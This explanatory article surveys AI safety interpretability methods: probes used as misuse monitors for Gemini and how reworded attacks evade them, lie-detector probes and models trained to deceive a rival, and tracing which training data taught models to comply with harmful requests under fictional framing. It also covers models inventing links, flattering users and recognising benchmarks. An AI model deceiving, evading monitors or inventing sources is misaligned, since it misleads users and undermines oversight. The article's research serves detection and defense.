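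A probe is calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which it gives an 80% probability of being bad are in fact bad. Developers often train probes on equal numbers of good and bad answers, and a probe calibrated on that mixture will greatly overestimate the probability when bad answers are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is bad, a reported probability of 95% corresponds to a true probability of only about 1.9%. If only the base rate has changed, the developer can correct this by lowering $b$ by 6.9, the natural logarithm of 999, which leaves the ranking of answers and the AUROC unchanged. But a change in the kind of text the probe receives can also alter the ranking, and adjusting $b$ can't correct that.

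### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues ran into this problem when they moved from short prompts to long ones. They trained their probes on activations from halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short single prompts. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so they built test prompts that placed a short request for help with an attack before, after or inside a huge amount of ordinary code. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of these requests.

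Averaging fails because the harmful part is so small. A request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes about 0.01% of the average. An attention probe is meant to help by giving important tokens more weight. With a single attention head, it computes

$$f = \sum_j a_j\,(v\cdot y_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot y_j}}{\sum_k e^{q\cdot y_k}},$$

where $y_j$ is the activation at token $j$ after a small neural network has processed it. Training sets $v$, which scores each token, and $q$, which determines how much each token counts. But the weights still have to add up to 1. Suppose that each of the 100 harmful tokens gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, they make up 94% of the total, and in a prompt of 900,000, under 2%. The standard attention probe missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts.

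The design that Kramár and colleagues selected takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute the signal. The probe missed only 3% of the attacks in long prompts, although its training included no long prompts. Taking a maximum can also cause false alarms, because a longer prompt is more likely to contain a stray high score. One design that took the maximum over single tokens caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

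| Detector | Attacks in long prompts missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Reworded attacks missed | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
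| Maximum over single tokens, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% | 38.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. An automated search through about 2,500 designs also arrived at probes that take a maximum over tokens, which is some evidence that the idea is sound. The table also shows two weaknesses that a better architecture didn't fix. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had reworded to get past the monitor, twice as many as the judge missed, and 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation.

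The selected probe takes less than a ten-thousandth as much compute to run as a prompted judge model, because Gemini has already computed the activations. Its accuracy is close to the judge's, but which of the two is better depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. Earlier in the project, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1, and the probe had a lower error than the judge, Flash (0.88% against 1.32%). But the probes missed far too many attacks, so the researchers raised the weight to 5. With that final weighting, Flash had the lower error, 2.04% against 2.64%.

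They got the best results by combining the two. The probe's score is used alone when it is very low or very high, and the uncertain prompts in between go to Flash. By passing on about 8% of prompts, they reached a lower error than either detector alone, which is possible because the two make different mistakes. The size of the saving is less certain, because an appendix puts the share passed on at about 3%, and elsewhere the paper reports that a combination can beat Flash at a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are also wide and most of the operating points overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

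When attacks are rare, it makes sense to follow a filter that uses little compute with a more careful check. On short prompts, the selected probe caught 91% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1.3% of the requests it flagged would be attacks. Google DeepMind used the findings when it deployed probes against misuse in Gemini products. The experiments covered only prompts, so they did not test whether probes can detect misbehaviour in the model's own answers.

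### Directions, features and descriptions

Logistic regression is one way to find a direction in the activations. A simpler way is to subtract one average from another,

$$w = \mu_{\text{bad}} - \mu_{\text{clean}},$$

as Vennemeyer and colleagues did for praise. The developer needs the same labelled examples but no training procedure. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) compares the two methods on true and false statements. Suppose that truth lies along one direction and some unrelated property lies along another that partly overlaps with it. Logistic regression tilts its direction away from the unrelated property, because this reduces errors, and the result no longer points exactly along truth. In a difference of means, the unrelated property cancels out, provided that it is equally common in both groups. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the difference of means had more effect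 on the model's outputs when the researchers intervened on it.

If the unrelated property is more common in one group, it doesn't cancel out and becomes part of the difference of means. This is especially likely with very small samples. Earlier researchers had made a direction from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", by subtracting the activations for one answer from those for the other. When Von Klinski and colleagues tested that direction, its AUROC for separating true answers from false ones was 0.549, barely above chance.

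Sparse autoencoders start without labels. They approximate the activations as a sum,

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where the $d_i$ are directions, between about 16,000 and a million of them in the autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for Gemma-2-9B, and all but a few of the strengths $f_i$ are zero for any given token. Each direction is a feature. Researchers work out what a feature tracks afterwards, by looking at the texts that activate it. To build a detector, they still need labelled examples. They pick the features whose average strength differs most between the two groups and fit a logistic regression to those.

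Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested detectors built on sparse autoencoders on 113 classification tasks. They asked whether a developer who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data would gain from adding these detectors to the options. The developer would have chosen them for 14 of the tasks, and average performance on fresh test data would have fallen slightly. The detectors also didn't help when examples were few or heavily unbalanced. They did no better than ordinary logistic regression when examples were mislabelled, and worse when the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

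One task was to recognise the phrase "living room", with the test prompts translated into another language. One of the eight features that best separated the training examples was for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature for mentions of living rooms raised the AUROC by 0.024. Readable features make this kind of error easier to notice, although Kantamneni and colleagues got many of the same insights from ordinary probes. The detector also loses any information that the sum of features leaves out.

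Other methods describe activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a copy of the model to answer questions about activations recorded from another prompt. Software rescales the recorded activations and inserts them into the copy's processing at placeholder positions. The training questions have known answers, such as the words before or after the recorded position, or the contents of the system prompt. A developer can then ask about any property in plain English without labelling new examples.

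This flexibility makes errors harder to see. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots, where a concept is present in the activations but the oracle doesn't mention it. A "no" from an oracle is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent. Positive answers also need checking, because the oracle is a language model and could be guessing from other information it recovers about the prompt.

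Natural language autoencoders don't need question-and-answer training. As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains, they consist of two copies of the model. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and tests whether the descriptions reveal things that the model can't or won't state. One test uses English essays by native speakers of nine different languages and checks whether the descriptions reveal the writer's native language. To check that this knowledge is hidden, the researchers also ask Qwen3-8B for the writer's native language directly, in 32 different wordings.

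A description can allow a good reconstruction without being a good explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstruction goal doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. The two copies could in principle settle on a private code. An initial round of supervised training and a penalty for drifting away from it keep the descriptions in fluent English. Even a fluent description may capture only something that usually accompanies the activation. A developer can use descriptions to get ideas about what to look for, then test those ideas with a probe or an intervention.

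### What the score measures

A probe can also do well because it has learned the task itself, with the activations serving only to identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes to label words by part of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe on the random labels. A probe can only succeed at this control task by memorising words. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

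$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's slightly higher accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but argues that this one doesn't resemble a language task, because it always gives "love" the same label, while in English "love" can be a noun or a verb.

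Researchers now design controls for the specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help it solve a task if copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising the position. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

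Control tasks don't help if the training data contain a misleading cue, meaning another property that happens to coincide with the label. Von Klinski and colleagues checked whether eight lie detectors from earlier research relied on such cues. Lie detectors are hard to validate because nobody can directly check what a model believes. The researchers therefore counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. They had three models answer questions truthfully as an assistant and falsely while playing roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

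Most of the detectors had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B, but they could have been recognising the role-play instruction that came before every false answer and no true answer. When the researchers put the same role-play instruction before both true and false answers, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328 and another's from 0.862 to 0.438, while two others hardly changed.

A further test separated truth from following instructions. The model was told to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and each detector scored a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong answer in square brackets. All but one of the detectors performed below chance, with AUROCs from 0.03 to 0.39, which suggests that they had partly learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions. The remaining detector scored high, but it had ranked answers the wrong way round in the original role-play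 test, so its score here is not good evidence that it detects truth.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts and added cases in which the instructions demanded a wrong answer. The probe scored 0.976 when both answers followed the same role-play instruction. It also scored 1.000 on the bracket test, but they had designed the training data to remove that cue. Some cues probably remain unknown, since one of the older detectors on Gemma 4 31B passed all three tests for known cues almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 with matched role-play instructions.

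Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how such a cue can lead researchers to conclude wrongly that a model has learned to hide the truth or has stopped representing it. In his experiment, a model is given a secret value, 0 or 1, and has to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. He trained Gemma-2-9B until it deceived the rival every time, then fitted a truth probe using only conversations with the ally. On conversations with the rival, the probe's AUROC was 0.006. With an ally, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so the probe's training data could not distinguish between them. A probe that tracks the required answer will be almost perfectly wrong about the truth when the model has to lie.

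When Jayabahu included conversations with the rival in the training data, the AUROC on rival conversations rose to 1.000. The activations had already contained the true value. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, which may explain part of the improvement. Because the prompt states the secret value, the probe may simply be reading a copy of that value. Even so, a developer who wants to detect lies has to include cases where the situation calls for lying. Otherwise the probe may measure compliance, which would be especially harmful if its score became a reward in training.

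Refitting a probe can be misleading in a similar way. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions without changing its weights. For one instruction, a newly fitted probe and a probe carried over from another instruction were both perfect on held-out ally conversations. On the same set of rival conversations, the new probe scored 0.080 and the carried-over probe scored 0.986. So when developers keep refitting probes during training, a change in readings between two versions of a model may come from the refitting rather than from the model.

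### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A filter like the one for Gemini only has to recognise harmful requests, whether or not Gemini uses the same information to write its answer. A developer who wants to change a behaviour by changing the signal also needs to know whether the model uses that signal to produce the behaviour. Activations carry a lot of information about the input, and the model may ignore much of it when producing a particular answer. A probe can pick up any information that separates the labelled examples, even if later layers never use it.

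*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a direct test that removes the property from the activations and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the full procedure. Researchers first confirm that the activations contain the property. They then remove it and measure the drop in performance, compare this with the drop from removing the same amount of random information, and check that adding the property back restores performance. The random comparison matters because almost any damage to the activations makes a model somewhat worse.

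*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a model that did worse than chance at a forced choice involving a repeated name. A linear direction in the model's activations encoded whether the name had appeared before. Accuracy fell from 31.7% to 29.0% when the researchers removed this direction once, and to 23.0% when they subtracted four times as much. Random directions made little difference. These results contradict the plausible guess that the direction was causing the errors, since removing it should then have improved accuracy. The contrast with the random directions was clear in the original model but much narrower in a retrained copy.

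Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features a probe relies on with the features that affect the model's answers. They took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B and instructed the model to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. Using a sparse autoencoder, they ranked features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly small changes in them affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared in both rankings, though 0.6 would be expected by chance. Across five repetitions, removing the shared features changed an average of 10.5% of answers, compared with 5.9% for an equal number of features that only the probe relied on and 1.0% for random features. In their main run, removing the features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's output more than removing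 the shared features did.

So a probe's reading can change a lot while the answers stay mostly the same. Even the features that controlled the answers didn't control honesty. In a sample of 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy did not improve. The evidence comes from one probe in one model, and some of the features that only the probe relied on clearly affected the answers.

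Steering tests the same question by adding the direction instead of removing it. The developer checks that the behaviour changes more than it does with a random direction of the same size, and that the text remains coherent, since a large enough change to the activations will disrupt any model. Genadi and colleagues' sycophancy probe was accurate but unreliable for steering, so high accuracy can't replace this test. A failed steering test is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the model may store the same information in several places, and changing one may not be enough.

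## Finding the training data behind a behaviour

OpenAI could trace its models' mentions of goblins to a reward because it could search for the word. Most behaviours aren't tied to a particular word. If a model starts to comply with requests it used to refuse, the training examples responsible may share no vocabulary, and a preference dataset can contain hundreds of thousands of pairs. Researchers call the search for these examples training data attribution.

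Removing the suspected examples and retraining can confirm an attribution, but testing every pair this way would take a separate training run for each. Researchers therefore rank the pairs with a score that takes less compute to calculate, and retrain only to check the highest-ranked ones. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has published two studies that use activations for this purpose. One starts from a behaviour that training has already produced, and the other tries to predict the effects of training from the data alone.

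### A behaviour that appeared during DPO

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes its training data and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can repeat one stage of training with altered data. The paper compared the 7-billion-parameter model just before and after DPO.

Both checkpoints refused harmful requests presented on their own, but the DPO checkpoint sometimes complied when a harmful request ended with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. A safety test that used only harmful requests on their own would have missed the problem. Xiao and Aranguri took 120 prompts with such instructions from real conversations and sampled 100 answers to each. A judge model, which agreed with a human annotator on 90.6% of a sample of 500 answers, rated 7.63% of the DPO checkpoint's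 answers as harmful and almost none of the earlier checkpoint's. The rate varied widely between prompts. For a request to spread false information about a competitor, the compliance rate was 0% without a word limit and 95% with one. In the 32-billion-weight model, the average rate was 25%.

The institute built the dataset's 378,341 preference pairs automatically. For each prompt, it sampled answers from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and one of the others, chosen at random, became the rejected one. Nobody had put harmful examples in the dataset on purpose, but if GPT-4o scored a harmful answer above a refusal, the resulting pair could teach the model to comply.

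### Ranking the pairs

Xiao and Aranguri represent both the behaviour and each training pair as a difference in activations. Take a prompt $p$ that the model refused before DPO, with answer $r_0$, and complied with afterwards, with answer $r_1$. The behaviour vector is

$$v = \bar a(p, r_1) - \bar a(p, r_0),$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activation over the tokens of the answer at one layer. A training pair $d$, with prompt $x_d$, preferred answer $y_d^+$ and rejected answer $y_d^-$, gets a vector of the same kind:

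$$v_d = \bar a(x_d, y_d^+) - \bar a(x_d, y_d^-).$$

They compute both vectors by running the finished texts through the checkpoint from before DPO. The score of a pair is the cosine similarity of the two vectors,

$$\mathrm{score}(d) = \frac{v\cdot v_d}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert v_d\rVert},$$

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Training on a pair with a high score should push the model towards the behaviour.

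A single prompt would give a noisy vector, so Xiao and Aranguri averaged the vectors from 150 requests. They had another model write 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 that drew harmful answers only from the DPO checkpoint, and only when the prompt included a formatting instruction. They call the average a probe, although it is a difference of means and not a trained classifier. Steering the earlier checkpoint with it raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 29% on prompts with a formatting instruction and barely changed the rate on prompts without one.

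A web version of the study, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, describes the pairs at both ends of the ranking. In the five highest-scoring pairs, the preferred answer complies with the request and the rejected one refuses. Most of these requests are for sexual or crude comic fiction, and one is for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. In the five lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred answer refuses. One of these requests is for a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme, which few developers would want a model to turn down. The ranking therefore seems to separate compliance from refusal in general, so a developer still has to decide which refusals are right.

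### Removing and relabelling the pairs

Xiao and Aranguri compared the probe with two other ways of ranking the pairs. The gradient-based method, LESS, gives a high score to pairs that would change the model's weights in the same direction as training on examples of the harmful behaviour would. The judge model rates how toxic the two answers are, and ranks pairs by how much more toxic the preferred answer is. For each ranking, Xiao and Aranguri either removed the top pairs or swapped their labels, so that the rejected answer became the preferred one, and then repeated DPO from the earlier checkpoint.

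The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after retraining. With the original data it was 7.63%.

| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 swapped | 12,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped | Cost of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 | $30 |
| Gradient-based (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 | $320 |
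| Judge model | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 | $500 |
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 | – |

Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the dataset, reduced the rate of harmful answers by 63%, compared with 13% when 30,000 random pairs were removed. This is good evidence that the pairs the probe selected helped cause the behaviour.

The evidence that the probe ranks pairs better than its rivals is weaker. Its best result from removal was 2.86%, compared with 3.10% for the gradient-based method and 3.48% for the judge. These gaps are smaller than the change of up to a percentage point from removing random pairs, and the published error bars cover the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs. The judge reached its best result after removing only 3,000 pairs, so it would suit a developer who wants to discard little data. The probe's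 results improved steadily as more pairs were removed, whereas the gradient-based method did much worse at 30,000 than at 12,000. Xiao and Aranguri suspect that gradients become unreliable for pairs that do not closely resemble the behaviour.

Swapping the labels of the probe's top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%. Swapping 30,000 random pairs reduced them by 35%, so some of the improvement came from swapping labels, regardless of which pairs were chosen. Swapping the probe's pairs also lowered the model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 72.5% to 68.2%. Swapping random pairs lowered it to 68.5%, so the drop probably came from reversing thousands of labels, not from which pairs were swapped. Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs, instead of swapping their labels, left the mathematics score unchanged.

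The costs in the table cover only the ranking. To build the probe, Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 answers from each checkpoint for each of the 8,000 requests, with and without a formatting instruction. That comes to 3.2 million answers, more than four times the number in the training set, and a judge model scored them all. The gradient-based method used the same 150 selected prompts, while the judge's ranking needed none of this work. The probe is much cheaper if a developer already has examples of the behaviour, but may not be otherwise.

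The rankings also showed that some models in the pool were over-represented among the top-ranked pairs. Of the preferred answers written by InternLM-2.5-20B, 1.87% were in the probe's top 3,000 pairs, compared with 0.79% for the dataset as a whole. Xiao and Aranguri removed every pair with an answer from the four most over-represented models, and the rate of harmful answers fell to 2.33%. Removing the four identified by a variant that scores each pair by its closest match among the 150 vectors brought the rate down to 1.17%, the lowest in the study, but discarded at least a quarter of the dataset. Every ranking method gave a different set of four, and each removal cut the behaviour by more than half. The study did not include a run that removed four models at random, so it is hard to say how much the choice of models mattered.

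### Searching for behaviours nobody has named

The ranking requires examples of the behaviour, so somebody has to notice it first. Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find behaviours without knowing what to look for. They computed a vector for each of a random set of user prompts and training pairs, then arranged the similarity scores in a grid so that prompts and pairs with similar scores were next to each other. They then read the groups that emerged. One group contained answers with more bold text, and a separate count confirmed that bold markers had risen from about 1.1 to 6.1 per answer during DPO. Another contained longer replies to greetings, and a third, compliance with harmful requests.

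The paper says this search found the compliance triggered by formatting instructions, but Goodfire's web version makes a weaker claim. It says the researchers first discovered the behaviour in real conversations, through prompts with a very specific format, and that they do not claim the search alone would have found it again. In OLMo 3, a newer model family, the search led them to a group of harmful role-play prompts on which DPO raised the rate of harmful answers from 39.3% to 70.0%. They measured the increase on the same prompts that had formed the group, which probably exaggerates it, but the search did point to a real increase. The evidence for tracing a known behaviour is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence for discovering an unknown one.

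### Predicting the effects before training

Since DPO can strengthen any property that the preferred answers share, a developer can look for such properties before training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* does this for Dolci, the preference dataset used to train OLMo 3. Goodfire's researchers ran 259,842 pairs through a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been trained on demonstrations but not with DPO. They recorded which of about 65,000 sparse autoencoder features fired on each answer. Nanda recommended sparse autoencoders for cases like this one, where the researchers did not know in advance which concepts to look for.

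Single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the researchers grouped features that tend to fire together, which gave 814 groups. For pair $i$ and feature group $R_m$, they calculated

$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g\in R_m}\left(c_{i,g} - r_{i,g}\right),$$

where $c_{i,g}$ is 1 if feature $g$ fires on more than 1% of the tokens in the preferred answer and 0 otherwise, and $r_{i,g}$ is the same for the rejected answer. A positive value means that the concept is more common in the preferred answer.

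They then sorted the pairs into 512 clusters by the concepts that appeared in either answer, ignoring which answer was preferred. If the preference had influenced the clusters, finding a preference inside a cluster would have been circular. For each cluster $B_k$ they calculated

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \text{average of } u_{i,m} \text{ inside } B_k - \text{average of } u_{i,m} \text{ outside } B_k.$$

Suppose the features for refusal average −0.2 in a cluster of stories about crime and +0.1 in the rest of the dataset. Then $\Delta$ is −0.3, and the data in that cluster favour compliance far more than the rest. Subtracting the outside average also removes effects that occur across the whole dataset. For example, longer answers activate more features, so if preferred answers are usually longer, almost every concept would otherwise look preferred. The researchers kept only the results that had the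 same sign in both halves of the data.

A second version of the analysis selects pairs whose prompts share a concept, such as speculative physics, and tests how the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones. In both versions, a language model writes a short description of each cluster, and a person browses the strongest results and reads the examples behind them. The output is a list of hypotheses about what the model will learn, each linked to the training pairs responsible.

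### What the R² of 0.9 measures

To test the predictions, the researchers trained the model on Dolci with DPO. They sampled answers to Dolci prompts before and after, ran them through the sparse autoencoder, and measured how much each feature group had changed. They compared these changes with the differences between preferred and rejected answers in the data, and report an $R^2$ of 0.9. In general,

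$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (\Delta y_m - \widehat{\Delta y}_m)^2}{\sum_m (\Delta y_m - \overline{\Delta y})^2},$$

where $\Delta y_m$ is the observed change in feature group $m$, $\widehat{\Delta y}_m$ is the change that a straight line through the predictions would give, and $\overline{\Delta y}$ is the average change. A value of 0.9 means that the predictions account for 90% of the variation in how much different feature groups changed.

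Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the post announcing the work, uses this figure to support the broader claim that the company can accurately predict which behaviours training will amplify or suppress. The figure measures how well predicted changes in features matched the observed changes, not how many of the predicted behaviours appeared. The same autoencoder supplied both the predictions and the observations, so anything it fails to represent is missing from both. Large changes also dominate the $R^2$, so a bad prediction for a feature group that hardly changes overall would barely lower it, even though that group could hide a dangerous behaviour. The 0.9 comes from one model trained on one dataset and tested on prompts from that dataset.

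The $R^2$ was 0.58 for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt. The researchers expected a lower figure, because each kind often makes up only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs. So the prediction is more accurate for broad habits such as formatting and tone, which a developer would notice anyway, than for the narrow ones that are hardest to find by other means.

### What the Dolci data taught

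The feature analysis found many pairs in Dolci that favour compliance with unsafe requests. Goodfire reports that these requests often come with a fictional pretext. In one pair, the prompt describes an invented world without ethics and asks the model, in the role of a rogue AI, to find someone selling an illegal substance. The preferred answer complies and the rejected answer refuses. After DPO, the model tried to help a user who asked about an illegal weapon modification for a thriller, a request it had refused before.

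Standard safety benchmarks did detect this change. DPO reduced refusals of harmful requests in four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, the largest of which was trained on a different preference dataset, Tulu 3. DPO also reduced refusals of harmless requests, so a developer who measured only excessive refusals would have seen an improvement. The benchmarks could not show that fictional framing in the training data was partly responsible for the decline in safety.

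In a second case, the model included many more links after DPO when prompts asked for resources on sensitive topics. The researchers checked the links by hand and found that nearly all were invented. The model had learned to look helpful by citing sources, but not to cite real ones. General tests of knowledge and reasoning do not check links, and a judge that does not open them might even prefer such answers. A factuality test that opened the links would have caught the problem.

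A general evaluation did miss the third case. Goodfire's researchers expected DPO to make the model more sycophantic, but its scores on a set of sycophancy benchmarks hardly changed. Through the analysis by prompt, they then found a cluster of pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics that the model had answered neutrally before DPO but answered with praise for the user afterwards. They confirmed this with new prompts modelled on the cluster and a judge that scored praise on a seven-point scale. The benchmarks had too few such questions, if any, for the change to affect the average, which is the problem of mismatched prompts described earlier for failure rates.

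Some other findings were even less likely to show up in a test. One cluster consisted of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die from the smell. The preferred answers described the scene in detail, the rejected ones were refusals, and after DPO the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. The model also got better at naming the benchmark a question came from. This is a problem for evaluation, because a model that can recognise a benchmark may score well on it without being more capable.

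Searching only one stage of training can also miss some of the data behind a behaviour. When the researchers removed the fan fiction preference pairs they could find with a text search, DPO still strengthened the behaviour somewhat. They then found a much larger cluster of similar examples in the demonstrations used before DPO. Their explanation is that other preference pairs had encouraged fan fiction in general, which strengthened a behaviour the model already had.

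Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. It is building the techniques into Silico, a product for developers who train models, and the announcement invites readers to sign up for it. The second study found the same kind of faulty pair in a different dataset, but it is not an independent replication because the same company ran both studies. Other researchers could attempt one, since the OLMo 2 checkpoints and both preference datasets are public. The most useful replication would train several models for each ranking method, to test whether the probe's small advantage in removing harmful pairs is real.

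### How far a trained behaviour spreads

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University tested a related kind of prediction, about how far a behaviour learned on one topic carries over to others. They trained five models from different families on answers that all showed one persona, or consistent pattern of behaviour, which was either giving unsafe advice or being sycophantic. For example, after training a model on unsafe medical advice, they measured how often it gave unsafe advice about medicine and about do-it-yourself work.

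They found that the two rates were related by

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the two topics. If $\alpha$ were −0.5 and $\beta$ were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would do so for 31% of questions on the new topic, and one that reached 90% on medicine would reach about 61%.

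For medical and do-it-yourself advice, one line fitted all five models and a range of training settings with an $R^2$ of 0.97. In each of the 14 main combinations of topics, $R^2$ was at least 0.9. These figures measure how well the line fits the same models used to draw it. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and predicted the fifth, the median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. Some models clearly did not fit the pattern. After training on unsafe advice about extreme sports, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16 for medical questions, while the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66.

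The line also depends on which layers training changes. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers, the slope for the spread of unsafe medical advice to do-it-yourself questions was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Common ways of restraining training, such as limiting the size of the weight changes, altered the slope by at most 0.13 in the model they examined most closely. These methods reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the behaviour.

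This is a more limited forecast than the one Goodfire attempts. A developer needs results from earlier models on both topics to draw the line, and must then train the new model and measure the behaviour on the original topic before using it. The line can predict how much a known behaviour will spread to a chosen topic, but a developer could not use it to discover that physics was worth testing. Mukherjee and colleagues used demonstrations rather than preference pairs, so their results neither confirm nor contradict Goodfire's.

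The two studies differ in how far sycophancy seemed to spread. In the Carnegie Mellon experiments it spread almost completely, so a model trained to flatter users about legal questions flattered them about as often on finance, security and sport. After DPO on Dolci, the increase in flattery seemed to be confined to odd physics questions. The share of sycophantic data may explain the difference, since every training answer in the Carnegie Mellon experiments was sycophantic, while the physics pairs were a tiny part of Dolci. The model trained on Dolci had also scored high on the general benchmarks before DPO, which left less room for an increase. A developer who finds flattery in one cluster of training data needs to test other topics too, because neither study shows how much sycophantic data is enough to make the habit spread.

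## Choosing what to change in training

Xiao and Aranguri removed harmful preference pairs or swapped their labels. A developer can also keep the data and change the prompt, the activations or the reward during training. All these changes aim to remove the incentive for the unwanted behaviour. A formula for the result of training shows where that incentive comes from and how large the correction should be.

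### How an accidental reward changes a model's answers

*Anatomy of Post-Training* builds on a known formula for the model that training with a KL penalty would ideally produce. For a prompt $x$, the best possible model gives answer $y$ the probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $r$ is the reward, and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for $r$ and substitute the result into the training objective. For any model $\pi$, the objective becomes

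$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right] = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so the maximum is at $\pi^*$.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two equally helpful answers. One opens with a compliment, and the reward gives it an extra 0.7 for flattery. If $\beta$ is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by $e^{0.7/0.5} = e^{1.4}$, or about 4.06. Its probability rises from 50% to $4.06/5.06$, about 80%. If the developer subtracts the 0.7 from that answer's reward, the two answers score the same and the probability returns to 50%.

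The size of the effect depends on $\beta$ and the starting probability. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the same 0.7 would raise the probability to 99.9%. With a $\beta$ of 0.5 but a starting probability of 1%, the flattering answer would reach only about 4%, so training mostly strengthens habits the model already has.

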